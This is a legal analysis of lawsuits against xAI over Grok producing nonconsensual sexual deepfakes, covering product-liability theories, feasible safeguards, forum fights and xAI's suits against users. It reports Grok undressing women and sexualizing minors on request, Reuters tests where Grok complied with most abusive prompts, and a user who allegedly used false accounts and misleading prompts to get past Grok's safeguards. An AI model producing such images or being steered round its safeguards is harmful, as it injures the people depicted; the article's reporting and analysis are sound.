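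The public debate over the DEFIANCE Act has mostly been about companies that carry deepfakes made by others, rather than companies like xAI, whose own model makes them. Riverfront Times' *The Senate Passed a Deepfake Bill in January* says that the bill would make individuals liable, not the platforms where deepfakes circulate. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a policy group that supports the bill, takes the same view, according to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a page that tracks where members of Congress stand. But in 2024, Senator Cynthia Lummis said that an earlier version could bring a flood of lawsuits against platforms trying in good faith to remove deepfakes.

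Semblen reports that OpenAI supports the bill. The company may not expect to be a target of lawsuits, or it may trust its filters to prevent them.

The bill keeps the 2022 law's requirement of nudity or explicit sexual content, so the woman in a bikini would still have no claim. It also has no provision on earlier conduct, and US courts normally assume that a new liability applies only to conduct after the law takes effect. Victims of the January pictures could probably use the bill only if a company continued to disclose those pictures after it became law.

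The House has not voted on the DEFIANCE Act. As of December 2, the Senate's bill was being held at the House desk, according to Semblen, so it had not gone to a committee. Riverfront Times says the bill has been in the House Judiciary Committee since May 2025, but that must be the House's own version, because the Senate had not yet passed its bill then. Paris Hilton, who says more than 100,000 explicit deepfakes of her exist online, went to the Capitol on November 17 to ask for a vote, CBS News reported in *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote on deepfake porn bill* (2026). The campaign group Fight for the Future warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if the House does not act before its December break. Any bill that has not passed both chambers expires when the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

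## Is an image editor that undresses people a defective product?

A woman whom Grok showed in a bikini may have no claim under the laws on sexual images, but she can still sue over how xAI built Grok. Product liability law makes a company pay when a defect in its product injures someone, and this doesn't depend on how much clothing a picture shows. A product liability claim may also help her get past Section 230, as it did for the parents who sued over Snapchat's speed filter.

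Most of the victims have argued that Grok's image editor is a defective product. St. Clair, for example, calls Grok's feature for making nonconsensual fakes a design defect, Dataconomy reported. She says xAI could have foreseen that people would use it for harassment.

### What makes a design defective

California courts have two tests for a design defect, and a plaintiff has to pass only one of them.

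Under the consumer expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The test works best for failures that people can judge from everyday experience, such as brakes that give out on a new car. The Tennessee teenagers rely on it. So do the parents in *Raine v. OpenAI*, who blame ChatGPT for their son's suicide, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal. With Grok, a lot depends on whose expectations count, because a subscriber who paid for spicy mode expected sexual pictures, while a woman who posted a selfie on X probably didn't expect X's own chatbot to reply with a fake image of her undressed.

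Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. The jury considers how serious and how likely the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, and what that design's cost and drawbacks would have been. California's version of the test is unusually friendly to plaintiffs because once a victim shows that the design caused her injury, the company has to prove that the benefits were greater. *Defective by Design*, Baldocchi's law review note on St. Clair's suit, explains that New York, where she filed, leaves the burden on the plaintiff.

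In the January class action, Berger Montague lists four defects in Grok: it had no safeguard to ensure that the people shown in revealing pictures had consented to them, it created such pictures, it posted them, and it could not delete its own posts when the person in them asked. The firm gets the risk-benefit test backwards, alleging that the risks of the design are "significantly outweighed by any benefit". This is obviously a slip, and the lawyers have since amended the complaint.

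Berger Montague also pleads a manufacturing defect as a fallback. That normally means one item came off the production line different from the others, such as a cracked bottle. The theory fits Grok badly, because every user had the same software. But if xAI argues that it never meant Grok to undress real people, the lawyers can answer that the product didn't match its maker's design.

Al-Khatahtbeh also has a failure-to-warn claim. A company must warn people about dangers that it knew of or could have known of when it sold the product. It is hard for her to show that a warning would have changed anything, because a notice in the app would hardly have stopped a stranger who wanted to humiliate her. Her best argument is probably that X should have warned its users that anyone could have Grok edit their photos, and that she would then have kept hers off X.

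Negligence concerns the company's behavior, not the condition of the product. The plaintiff has to show that the company owed her reasonable care, failed to take it and so caused her harm. On July 24, 2025, eleven days before Grok Imagine came out, a senior xAI employee posted on X that the company "urgently" needed people for its safety team. When a user expressed surprise that xAI did safety at all, the employee replied, "working on it." Berger Montague cites the post as evidence of carelessness. A jury might remember it, but it proves little by itself because companies often hire urgently.

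The type of injury is a problem for all of these claims, because judges developed product liability mainly for physical injuries and property damage, while most of Grok's victims describe distress, fear and damage to their reputations. California allows people to recover for distress without a physical injury in some negligence cases, mainly when the company owed a duty directly to them. That is presumably why the teenagers' lawyers call their clients "direct victims". xAI can argue that strict liability, which does not require carelessness, does not cover distress alone.

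### Is Grok a product at all?

Strict liability applies only to products. xAI could argue that Grok is a service, or that the plaintiffs are really objecting to what its pictures express. Courts have generally refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product, even when following them is dangerous.

The best-known ruling on a chatbot came from a federal court in Florida on May 21, 2025. A mother had sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, the company argued that its chatbot was software and not a tangible good, but the judge refused to dismiss the case. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* (2025) summarizes the judge's reasoning that the app counts as a product as long as the defect lies in its design and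 not in the ideas or expressions within it.

Lawyers disagree about how much the ruling settled. Chambers and Partners' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a practice guide, treats it as confirmation that courts are extending to AI the approach they already took to social media, which is to look at how a feature works. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*, written from the companies' side, says it is still an open question whether the chatbot was a product. The more cautious reading seems right, because the ruling only let the claims go ahead and the parties settled before anyone had to prove them.

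Design is hard to separate from expression in an image generator, because the victim's injury comes from a picture, and a picture is expression. The plaintiffs therefore have to base their claims on something other than the picture itself, such as the missing filter or the automatic public reply, which look like design choices. xAI can answer that a filter is just a rule about which pictures Grok may make, and that the plaintiffs are therefore still challenging content.

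California's courts have been less receptive to product liability claims than the Florida ruling might suggest. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* reports that the court in *K.G.M. v. Meta* was unwilling to extend product liability to social media, and argues that California should do so. X Corp. is likely to cite that decision, but other judges don't have to follow it, and the federal judges in San José will have to predict what California's supreme court would do. The jury in *K.G.M.* still found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features that harmed young users, which suggests that the Grok victims' negligence claims may survive even if their strict liability claims don't.

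More California rulings may come from a group of suits against OpenAI, which the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated in February 2026 as the "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases" (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). The name is not a ruling that ChatGPT is a product, and the order put challenges to the complaints on hold. Google argued in San José in May that product liability is a poor fit for a chatbot's changing outputs, according to Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). OpenAI has told a Florida court that ChatGPT can't be considered a product, "much less a defective one", in the words of Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. A New Jersey bill would treat chatbots as products, as the title of EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* indicates.

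The National Law Review describes another argument developers have, that nobody can trace a particular output to a particular piece of programming. This makes it hard to say which part of the design was defective or what a better design would look like. The argument is serious when a chatbot has fed a user's delusions over months of conversation. It seems weaker against the Grok plaintiffs, who complain that xAI put no effective safeguards between the model and the public, so they don't need to know why the model produced a particular image.

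### Victims who never used Grok

In California, people can sue over a product they never used. In 1969 the state's supreme court let bystanders sue after a defect in somebody else's car allegedly caused a crash. The court thought bystanders might deserve even more protection than buyers, who can inspect a product or choose a safer one. That reasoning fits Al-Khatahtbeh well, since she had no control over which image generator the strangers who replied to her used.

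Courts have yet to settle how this applies to AI. Several people who were not the users have sued OpenAI. A woman who says ChatGPT reinforced her stalker's delusions is suing for design defect, failure to warn and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*. The family of a victim of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University has also sued, The National Law Review reports. A third case is on behalf of Suzanne Adams, whose son killed her and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. Judge Seeborg, who decided *Bouck*, has the related case about the son. He refused OpenAI's request to pause or dismiss it in favor of the state case, and accused the company of having repeatedly misstated the law, Courthouse News reported. That ruling was about which court should go first, so it doesn't help anyone prove a defect.

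In those cases ChatGPT produced text, and a person then did something violent. When Grok's account posted a sexual picture under a woman's photo, the output injured her directly. Grok plaintiffs shown in publicly posted pictures therefore have a shorter chain of causation to prove than most of the people suing OpenAI.

### Would the safer design have worked?

To win under the risk-benefit test, the plaintiffs need a safer design that xAI could realistically have used. Berger Montague and the teenagers' lawyers both describe one with safeguards at several stages, from the training data to the finished picture, based on what they say OpenAI, Google and other companies do. For nearly every safeguard, Berger Montague alleges that "the deepfakes would never have been created" if xAI had used it properly. This claim is too strong, because safeguards at different stages stop different pictures.

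The earliest safeguard is to filter sexual material out of the training data. OpenAI and Google both do this, according to the firm, which cites the companies' documents. A model trained on few nude images is worse at generating them, so filtering might have protected Jane Doe 4 and others whom Grok allegedly showed nude. It would have done much less for the women shown in bikinis, because a filter for sexual material would leave in most swimwear photos from holidays and shopping catalogs. A strict filter also removes medical pictures, classical paintings and photos of breastfeeding, and it makes the model worse at generating lawful nudes.

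The teenagers' lawyers go further and allege that no one can build a model that makes sexual images of adults and reliably stop it from making them of children, because it has learned what both look like and can combine them. If they are right, the only safe design is one that makes no explicit images at all, and xAI's written instruction to Grok to avoid child abuse material was never going to be enough. But that design would be more expensive, since xAI would have to give up a lawful line of business. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the claim that filters at the later stages would have prevented the pictures.

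Screening the request comes next. AI Forensics found that users on X asked for these pictures in plain words, so even a crude screen would have caught many of the requests in January. But the same words can be harmless or abusive depending on the photo. A swimwear shop might type "Put her in a bikini" with a picture of its own model, and someone else might type it with a picture of a 14-year-old girl. A screen strict enough to stop every abusive request would also refuse the shop, and a woman who wants to see herself in a swimsuit before buying it.

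Berger Montague quotes a version of Grok's system prompt, published by xAI, which told Grok that, unless instructed otherwise, "you have no restrictions on adult sexual content". The firm concludes that xAI programmed Grok to make any adult sexual picture a user wanted. That may go too far, because the text comes from the instructions for one of Grok's chat models. The plaintiffs will need xAI's internal records to show that it also governed photo edits on X.

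Checking the uploaded photo can reveal some of what the written request leaves out. Software can detect a face and estimate the person's age, though it makes mistakes with teenagers close to 18. It can also compare the file with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, one of the measures the teenagers' lawyers call standard. That comparison might have protected the August plaintiff if somebody gave Grok an old recording of her. It would not flag a yearbook picture, because the picture is not a known abuse image.

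Consent is the hardest thing to detect, because a photo of a woman who agreed to an edit looks the same as a photo of one who didn't. Musk's stated policy on nudity required telling real people from imaginary ones, which is also difficult now that AI-made faces look real. On X, however, xAI had a much simpler signal. Most requests were replies to someone else's post, so the person asking for the edit was usually not the person who had posted the photo. Grok could have refused to edit people in other users' photos without their permission. This would have blocked many harmless edits, such as putting a friend in a Santa hat. It would not have stopped a stranger from saving a photo and uploading it himself, or Jane Doe 4's stepfather, who was using the app in private. But the rule would have been easy to implement, and it would not have required judging what is sexual.

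Checking the finished picture before anyone sees it is probably the most useful single safeguard, because it works however the user phrased the request. Some form of this check was clearly feasible, since The New York Times and CCDH both used AI tools to sort Grok's pictures after they were posted, and xAI could have run a similar check before posting them.

No such check is perfect, and at Grok's scale even small error rates produce many mistakes. Grok's account posted about 4.4 million images in nine days, and the Times estimated that at least 1.8 million of them were sexual images of women. Suppose a filter had caught 95% of the sexual images and wrongly blocked 2% of the rest (both rates are invented for illustration). Using those totals, it would have stopped 1.71 million sexual images, missed 90,000, and mistakenly blocked about 52,000 of the other 2.6 million images. A company with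 that filter could reasonably say that it had tried. The plaintiffs allege that xAI either had no working filter of this kind or didn't use it effectively.

A filter for sexual content would still have let other kinds of humiliation through, possibly including the slur written on Al-Khatahtbeh's forehead and the picture of her without her hijab.

The last safeguard is to remove pictures after a report. It catches pictures that every earlier stage missed, but only if the victim finds them. It can't retrieve copies that people have already saved or remove files traded privately on Telegram. A fast system also removes some pictures that should stay up, because people sometimes report satire or news they dislike. The plaintiffs in the January class action make a narrower point that is harder to dispute. They say Grok's account had posted the picture and the woman in it was telling Grok that she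 objected, but Grok had no way to delete it.

Berger Montague and the teenagers' lawyers also say xAI should have hired outsiders to try to break the safeguards before release. Testing doesn't block images by itself, but when a plain request is enough to produce a prohibited image, an afternoon of testing should have found the problem.

### Tests after the January restrictions

Journalists checked xAI's fixes almost as soon as the company announced them. According to Baldocchi, the Associated Press found that someone with a free X account in California could still make nonconsensual images of other people. The AP article Baldocchi cites was last updated on January 13, a day or two before X announced its ban on edits of real people, so it probably shows only that the restriction to paying subscribers had gaps. The Verge reported on January 14, and WIRED on January 15, that Grok was still undressing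 people.

Reuters published a more systematic test on February 3. Nine of its reporters gave the Grok chatbot clothed photos of themselves and each other and asked for sexualized versions, often adding that the person had not agreed or would be humiliated. Grok produced such images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. With so few requests, the drop could be due to chance. The fix worked much better for public replies than for private use. Reuters found that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing such images in the same volume, which agrees with what AI Forensics and the Times had measured.

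The reporters gave the same or very similar requests to ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three refused. This is the best evidence that a safer design was available, because rivals were selling one. But the requests were unusually easy to recognize as abusive, since many stated that the person had not consented. In December 2025 WIRED had reported that basic requests could get ChatGPT and Gemini to edit photos of clothed women to show them in bikinis. The rivals' safeguards were therefore better than Grok's but incomplete, and xAI can argue that the plaintiffs are exaggerating the industry standard.

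A rule of evidence limits how the victims can use xAI's improvements. In federal court, a plaintiff can't prove that a product was defective, or its maker careless, by showing that the company fixed it after her injury. Otherwise companies would have a reason not to fix things. But she can use the fix to show that a safer design was feasible, if the company disputes that. So if xAI tells a jury that nobody could have stopped Grok's account from undressing women on request, the plaintiffs can point out that the company largely did so within two weeks. The rule is less of an obstacle for people injured after a fix. The first Arkansas case reportedly concerns April, and xAI made its fix in January.

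### Training on abuse images

The August plaintiff challenges an earlier stage of Grok's design, its training. According to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*, she alleges that xAI trained Grok on child abuse images, knowingly lets it create abusive images, and reuses those images to train it further.

A loop like this could arise without anyone planning it. If Grok's account posts a picture on X, and xAI collects posts from X as training material, the picture may end up in the next collection unless somebody filters it out. To prove that this happened, her lawyers would need lists of the files that xAI used for each version of the model, and would have to compare those files with the fingerprints of known abuse images. A newly generated picture has no fingerprint on any list until somebody finds it and adds it, so the recycled pictures would be harder to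 trace than the original recordings. The dates matter too, because a picture that Grok made in January can't have influenced a model that xAI had finished training in December.

She would then have to connect the training to her injury. The teenagers' lawyers say that a model can combine what it has learned about adult nudity and about children. If that is true, Grok might have produced the new pictures of her even if it had never trained on abuse material, and xAI could argue that the training made no difference to her. She might answer that copying the recordings into a training set was itself a wrong, whatever Grok later produced, but that claim is more about possessing illegal images than about a defective product.

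The claim against Stability AI has firmer public evidence. The company released Stable Diffusion 1.0 for anyone to download. CyberScoop reports that the training data for the Stable Diffusion models came from an unguided crawl of the internet, and that a 2023 Stanford study found a significant amount of explicit material in it, including child abuse images. The first version had a classifier meant to block sexual images, but because the model had been trained on such material, other developers could more easily build versions without that protection. Version 2.0 had stronger safeguards. The plaintiffs allege that Stability AI then weakened them because users complained that they were "prude" and "unpopular".

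If the plaintiffs can prove that sequence, Stability AI will find it hard to argue that a safer model wasn't feasible, because it had already released one. The rule about later fixes wouldn't help it either, since version 2.0 came out in 2022, well before anyone made the teenagers' pictures.

The plaintiffs still have to show that the app in the Tennessee case used a Stability AI model, and which version. Their case would be much weaker if the app was built on version 2.0 rather than version 1.0. They also have to address any changes the app's maker made. A manufacturer is generally not liable for a defect that someone else introduced later, so if the app's maker retrained the model to undress people, Stability AI can blame that company. The plaintiffs answer that such changes were foreseeable once Stability AI had released a model that could generate sexual images and lacked adequate built-in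 safeguards.

The Stanford study came out after Stability AI released the first version of its model, so it can't show what the company knew at the time. The plaintiffs allege that the company knew anyway, but for a negligence claim they only need to show that it should have checked.

### When the user is the wrongdoer

xAI's most natural defense is that somebody else did this. A man who turns a child's photo into abuse material is committing a crime, and the law sometimes treats a deliberate crime as breaking the chain of cause between a company's mistake and the victim's injury. OpenAI is making a version of this argument about the Florida State shooting. It says it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. xAI's argument is stronger where the user worked to defeat its safeguards, as the company alleges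 of a man it has sued, The Next Web reported.

In California, though, misuse normally protects a manufacturer only if it was unforeseeable. If a design is careless because of the danger that people will abuse it in a certain way, the company can't escape liability by pointing out that someone did.

The question is therefore what xAI could foresee, and when. The plaintiffs have a good deal to work with:

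- Berger Montague cites an NBC News review from June 2023 that found many sexual deepfakes on X, some of which had stayed up for weeks.
- In July 2025 an xAI employee advertised that Grok Imagine had "a spicy mode that can do nudity".
- In August 2025 a reporter got topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity.
- On January 1, 2026, according to the teenagers' lawyers, a member of xAI's technical staff replied on X to a user who had pointed out that Grok was putting children in bikinis.

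xAI can hardly claim that it didn't know by early January how people were using Grok. Foreseeability is a closer question for pictures from the autumn of 2025, such as those of the first Tennessee girl. xAI could argue that the August episode, which involved an adult celebrity, gave no warning that a man in Tennessee would make pictures of schoolgirls. The plaintiffs will answer that anyone who sells a tool for making sexual pictures has to expect that some customers will upload photos of children.

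They also say that xAI not only foresaw the misuse but sold the feature that made it possible. Musk defended spicy mode in August 2025 by comparing it to the contest between VHS and Betamax, two rival videotape formats. The teenagers' lawyers read this as a reference to the pornography more widely available on VHS. In November, Grok's account posted instructions for making "NSFW" pictures, meaning sexual or violent ones. Berger Montague says that xAI advertised spicy mode as a benefit of its SuperGrok subscriptions, which cost $30 or $300 a month. Lieff Cabraser says the company kept doing so after the scandal.

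This evidence shows that xAI marketed nudity, but not that it marketed nudity of people who hadn't agreed to it. The difference matters because sexual pictures of adults are generally lawful. Some people used Grok to make sexual pictures of themselves. Baldocchi reports that Copyleaks, an AI detection company, thinks the trend on X began with adult performers doing this, and that other users then realized they could do the same to people who had not consented. A jury applying the risk-benefit test would have to count the lawful use as a benefit, but it could still conclude that xAI could have kept most of that benefit by limiting such edits to people who proved that the photo was of them.

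Annika Martin, one of the teenagers' lawyers, summarized the plaintiffs' argument on basic causation: "Without xAI, this harmful, illegal content could never, and would never, have existed." That is hard to deny for the exact files that Grok made. xAI may reply that the same man would have used one of the many other nudification tools, and that the girls would have suffered the same harm. The allegation that Jane Doe 4's stepfather chose Grok because it was less restrictive helps her, since it suggests that other companies' safeguards might have stopped him. xAI's argument is even less convincing for Grok's public replies on X, because few other tools would have posted the picture under the victim's own photo.

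The plaintiffs could win on all of this and still collect less than they expect. Under California law, when someone else is also to blame, a negligent company pays only its own share of the damages for distress and similar losses. If a jury valued a victim's distress at $200,000 and put 75% of the blame on the user, xAI would owe her $50,000. She would have to collect the other $150,000 from the user, who may be in prison or may never be identified.

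## How has xAI fought the cases?

xAI has blamed Grok's users since the scandal began. In January 2026 Musk posted that anyone who made illegal content with Grok would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it. xAI later opened a lawsuit against a user with a screenshot of that post, according to Tech Brew's *xAI sues a man for misusing Grok*. On January 14 Musk wrote that Grok should allow upper-body nudity only for imaginary adults. When Oregon and Virginia sued on November 23, the company again said that users had deliberately broken its terms and worked around its safeguards. When Bloomberg Law asked about the January class action, xAI sent back an automatic email reading "Legacy Media Lies."

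In court, xAI has so far argued more about procedure than about blame, especially about which court should hear each case. It has also sued several users, St. Clair and Minnesota. A federal judge declined to block Minnesota's ban on nudification tools, as Klasfeld (2026) reported in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*.

### Why Texas?

Since November 2024, the forum-selection clause in X's terms of service has sent lawsuits against X to the federal courts of northern Texas. X's headquarters are in Bastrop, in a different federal district. Law professor Eric Goldman told KQED that companies usually pick the courts where their facilities are, and called X's choice "a form of judge shopping."

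Republican presidents appointed ten of the eleven active judges in northern Texas, according to *Why Ashley St. Clair, MAGA influencer and Elon Musk’s ex, is taking* (Nolan, 2026). Most federal courts assign cases at random, but in this district the assignment depends on the division where a party files. One of the judges, Reed O'Connor, dismissed the OnlyFans creator's suit against X and has owned shares in Tesla, Musk's car company. He has sometimes refused to step aside from cases involving X, though he stepped aside at least once after his shares drew attention. Neither Musk nor X has explained the choice of court.

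Moving a case can also change the law that applies to it. The new court normally uses the original court's rules to decide which state's law governs. In 2013 the Supreme Court made an exception for plaintiffs who sue in one place after agreeing to sue in another. A Texas judge could therefore decide that Texas law governs Al-Khatahtbeh's case. She might then be unable to use the California statute that offers her fixed sums or California's generous test for design defects.

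The same 2013 decision makes these clauses hard to escape. In *Anthony Trupia v. X Corp., et al* (2026), Judge Noël Wise of the US District Court for the Northern District of California relied on the decision's rule that such clauses "should control except in unusual cases," though the plaintiff had not opposed the move to Texas. Another California judge sent a contested antitrust suit to Texas in October 2025 because the plaintiffs had not shown "grave inconvenience," according to MLex's *X wins transfer of US AI-agent antitrust litigation to Texas* (2025). A plaintiff who wants to stay in California usually has a better chance arguing that she never agreed to the clause.

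### The "Got it" button

The three X users in the January class action made that argument. xAI told Judge Pitts that each of them had twice clicked "Got it" on a notice about updated terms and had kept using their accounts through June. X's terms treat continued use as consent. The company added that three judges in the same district had already enforced X's clause.

The law firm Berger Montague replied that xAI had not proved any agreement. It said xAI produced no screenshot of either sign-up screen and never specified which plaintiff had seen which. The New Jersey man opened his account in March 2009, when the terms had no provision binding users to later versions. The firm also objected that xAI was relying on terms that had changed during the lawsuit.

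The clicks help xAI because they suggest that the plaintiffs at least saw a notice. But clicking "Got it" is weaker evidence of agreement than clicking "I agree," and many people click such a button just to dismiss the notice. Goldman told KQED that courts are inconsistent about updated terms and that a lot depends on how the page looks.

A ruling from another part of the country may help the plaintiffs a little. On August 11 a federal appeals court refused to enforce an arbitration clause on a website where tenants paid rent, because the company could change its terms at any time without telling anyone. *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes the decision. But the judges applied Maryland law, and X did show its users a notice.

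On September 28, Pitts refused to move the case to Texas or pause it, Law360 reported. The outcome alone doesn't show how he dealt with the "Got it" clicks. He may have found xAI's evidence of an agreement too weak, in which case xAI could present better evidence against another X user. Or he may have given weight to South Carolina Roe, who isn't alleged to use X and whose claims would be hard to send to Texas under X's terms. That second reason would help Al-Khatahtbeh much less, because she is suing alone and had an X account.

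The order came eight months after the South Carolina woman sued. xAI ordinarily can't appeal it until the case ends, but it can ask the Ninth Circuit to step in early if it thinks Pitts made a clear mistake. As of early December, there were no reports that it had asked.

### St. Clair lost the same fight in New York

St. Clair filed her suit in a New York state court. The same day, xAI moved it to the federal court in Manhattan and sued her in Texas, according to NewsNation's *Mother of Elon Musk’s child sues his AI company over sexual deepfake images*.

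St. Clair had asked for an immediate order against further deepfakes of her. The federal judge denied it within days but told xAI to explain why the court shouldn't grant one later. The judge also asked why the case shouldn't go to Texas, according to *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (Mealey's, 2026).

On June 23 the New York court enforced the clause. St. Clair had conceded that she had seen the terms, according to PPC Land, a trade news site, so she couldn't use the argument that the January plaintiffs made in California. She also objected that the terms didn't cover images other people made of her, but that didn't keep her case in New York.

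She then asked the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, for a writ of mandamus, an order that corrects a lower court's clear error before the case ends. In July the trial judge refused to delay the transfer while she waited, because she had not shown that her petition was likely to succeed, Mealey's reported. No decision on the petition had been reported by early December.

xAI's lawsuit against St. Clair is a separate case, although news reports often call it a countersuit. Law360's *X.AI LLC et al v. St Clair* lists it as a contract claim before Judge O'Connor. xAI says she broke her agreement by suing in New York, and does not accuse her of misusing Grok. The $75,000 it wants from her may have little to do with its actual losses, since a contract dispute between people from different states must exceed that amount to get into federal court.

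In April, St. Clair asked O'Connor to throw out xAI's suit against her, calling it "jurisdictional bullying" (Curley, 2026, *XAI's Suit Is 'Jurisdictional Bullying,' Musk Child's Mom Says*). In August, after the New York judge had ordered her own case to Texas, xAI asked O'Connor to keep its suit alive (Law360, *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*). By then the company had mostly got what it was entitled to under the clause. It could still win money from St. Clair, and other victims with X accounts may hesitate to sue if they think xAI will sue them back.

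### Grok's own terms were too faint to bind a user

xAI also has terms of its own for Grok, separate from X's. The 2025 version required people to sue in Tarrant County, Texas. The version that took effect on April 10, 2026, named the federal courts of northern Texas and the state courts of Tarrant and Wichita counties.

xAI lost when it tried to enforce these terms in *Skaggs v. X.AI*, a proposed class action about privacy. Austin Skaggs, who lives in California, had asked Grok about his finances and health, and he alleges that xAI disclosed users' private information to other companies. On August 13, 2026, Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused to send his case to Texas because neither of the screens he used had given him clear enough notice of the terms. PPC Land describes her order in detail.

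Grok's sign-up page had a black background and buttons for signing up with X, email, Apple or Google. A line below the buttons was for people who already had an account. After some empty space, a gray sentence at the very bottom said that anyone who continued agreed to xAI's terms. Freeman thought a new user would probably stop reading at the line about existing accounts, since it didn't apply to them. xAI pointed out that the links to the terms were white on black, but they hardly stood out because the words next to them were light gray.

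The notice was worse on the page where people typed their questions. xAI told the court that it was directly beneath the question box. Freeman called this "patently untrue," because the box was in the top third of the page and the notice was at the bottom, with blank space between them. The links there weren't underlined.

She agreed with xAI that someone who opens an optional account and uses it for months should expect some terms to apply, but she thought that wasn't enough without a notice the user was likely to see.

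xAI cited five earlier rulings that had enforced its own or X's clauses, including the one against St. Clair. Freeman found differences in all of them. In one, for example, X had shown users a banner about its new terms for a month, and the press had covered the change. That comes closer to the "Got it" notices in the January class action than anything Skaggs saw, so *Skaggs* doesn't settle whether X's own terms bind X's users.

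In a blog post, Goldman calls Grok's design "clearly deficient, but in easily avoidable ways," and expects xAI to appeal the ruling. xAI would probably have won this dispute if it had put a checkbox next to the terms. It can add one now, but that won't change what earlier users saw.

### Victims who never had an account

If Grok's terms did not bind a man who had opened an account and used it repeatedly, it is hard to see how they could bind a child who never saw either screen and whose photographer uploaded her picture. Courts sometimes hold outsiders to a contract, mainly when they claim a benefit under it or are closely involved in the dealings it covers. The Arkansas children are suing over injuries and don't claim any benefit from xAI's terms. The photographer's agreeing to the terms shouldn't count against them either, because his clients never authorized him to sign away their rights.

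A victim without an account can still have her case moved to Texas, because a federal judge may transfer any case for the convenience of the parties and witnesses. Unless a valid clause requires her to sue in Texas, xAI would have to show that Texas is clearly the better place, and the judge would normally give some weight to her choice of court. If such a clause applies, she has to show that her case is exceptional to avoid the transfer.

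Al-Khatahtbeh falls between these groups. She never had a Grok account, so *Skaggs* strengthens only the part of her case that was already strong. xAI and X Corp. are more likely to rely on her X account, and where she has to sue could then depend on the evidence of what X showed her and when.

### Should the victims have to use their real names?

In May, xAI asked Judge Pitts to undo an earlier order that allowed the plaintiffs in the January class action to use pseudonyms. It said they had not shown that they needed them to protect their privacy, according to Law360's *DOE v. X.AI Corp. et al*.

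US courts are public and people who sue normally have to give their names, a rule that favors xAI. In the Ninth Circuit a plaintiff can stay anonymous if her need outweighs the harm to the other side and the public's interest in knowing her name. Judges look at how serious the threatened harm is, whether her fear is reasonable and how vulnerable she is to retaliation.

Pitts refused xAI's request on July 30. He found the plaintiffs' fears of harm and retaliation reasonable, as Kim (2026) reported in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*.

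The experience of St. Clair, who sued under her own name, helps explain those fears. She told Fortune that the more she spoke out, the more people targeted her with images. When a plaintiff in a case about fake sexual pictures gives her name, people can use it to find the pictures or make new ones.

The ruling probably does little harm to xAI's defense. The company evidently knows which X accounts belong to the three users, since it told the court what they had clicked. It can question them and check their stories without publishing their names. Having to use their real names would have put more pressure on the plaintiffs and might have discouraged other victims from coming forward.

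### The request to wait for a criminal case

xAI also asked Pitts to pause the class action during related criminal proceedings. This was presumably about South Carolina Roe's father, whose arrest the company described in its motion.

The federal rule that fits best is section 3509(k) of Title 18. Under it, a child's civil suit over an injury must wait until the end of any pending criminal case over the same events in which the child is the victim. The rule is meant to protect the child by keeping a defendant's lawyers from suggesting at the criminal trial that the child is lying to win money in the civil case. It is therefore a little odd for a company to invoke it against the wishes of the victim suing it.

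Roe is the only one of the four plaintiffs with any known connection to a criminal case, and the pictures of the other three appeared publicly on X. A judge who thought the rule applied to Roe could have paused her claims and let the others continue. Judges can also pause a civil case at their own discretion. The best reason to do so is usually that the defendant also faces criminal charges and would have to choose between testifying in the civil case and staying silent. Charges against one of its users don't force that choice on xAI.

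The September order ended the matter in this case for now. The same rule could be a much bigger problem for the Arkansas families, because the victims are still children and the photographer in the first case faces criminal charges. xAI could therefore ask that court to wait until his prosecution ends.

The Tennessee teenagers have a similar difficulty. The trafficking law they rely on provides for pausing a civil suit while a criminal case over the same events is pending. xAI could cite this to ask for a delay, although the teenagers' lawyers could respond by dropping the trafficking claim.

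### Suing the users

On July 14, xAI sued a man police had arrested on charges of sexually exploiting minors. The lawsuit was one of the first by an AI company against a user for allegedly making explicit material, according to a Reuters story in Aaj News, *Musk's xAI sues Grok user over sexualised 'deepfakes'* (2026). xAI filed in the Wichita Falls division of northern Texas, and the case went to O'Connor.

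xAI alleges that the man opened several accounts under false identities and wrote misleading prompts to get around Grok's safeguards. By its account, Grok refused at least some of his requests, The Next Web reported. The company wants money and an order banning him permanently. It calls Grok a "neutral tool, subject to user control," which is also how a company would describe a product that it wants Section 230 to protect.

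In its complaint against a user, xAI quotes its rules forbidding "undressing or nudifying real persons." On enforcement, it says that in 2026 it had suspended 52,222 accounts and made 73,604 reports to NCMEC, which had led to at least 244 arrests. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* reproduces these passages. For the images made in January, it matters whether xAI already had the rule against undressing people and enforced it.

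The figures can support either side, because they show that xAI acts against some users but also how often people misuse its services. Riverfront Times' *Grok User Taken to Court for Creating CSAM* describes them as a sign of abuse on an "industrial scale." That may overstate the abuse, because a report can concern an uploaded file, and one person can cause many reports. xAI's figures work out to about one known arrest for every 300 reports. Police investigations take time, so the number of arrests should rise, but the ratio is also consistent with Lieff Cabraser's complaint that most of xAI's reports lacked the details police need.

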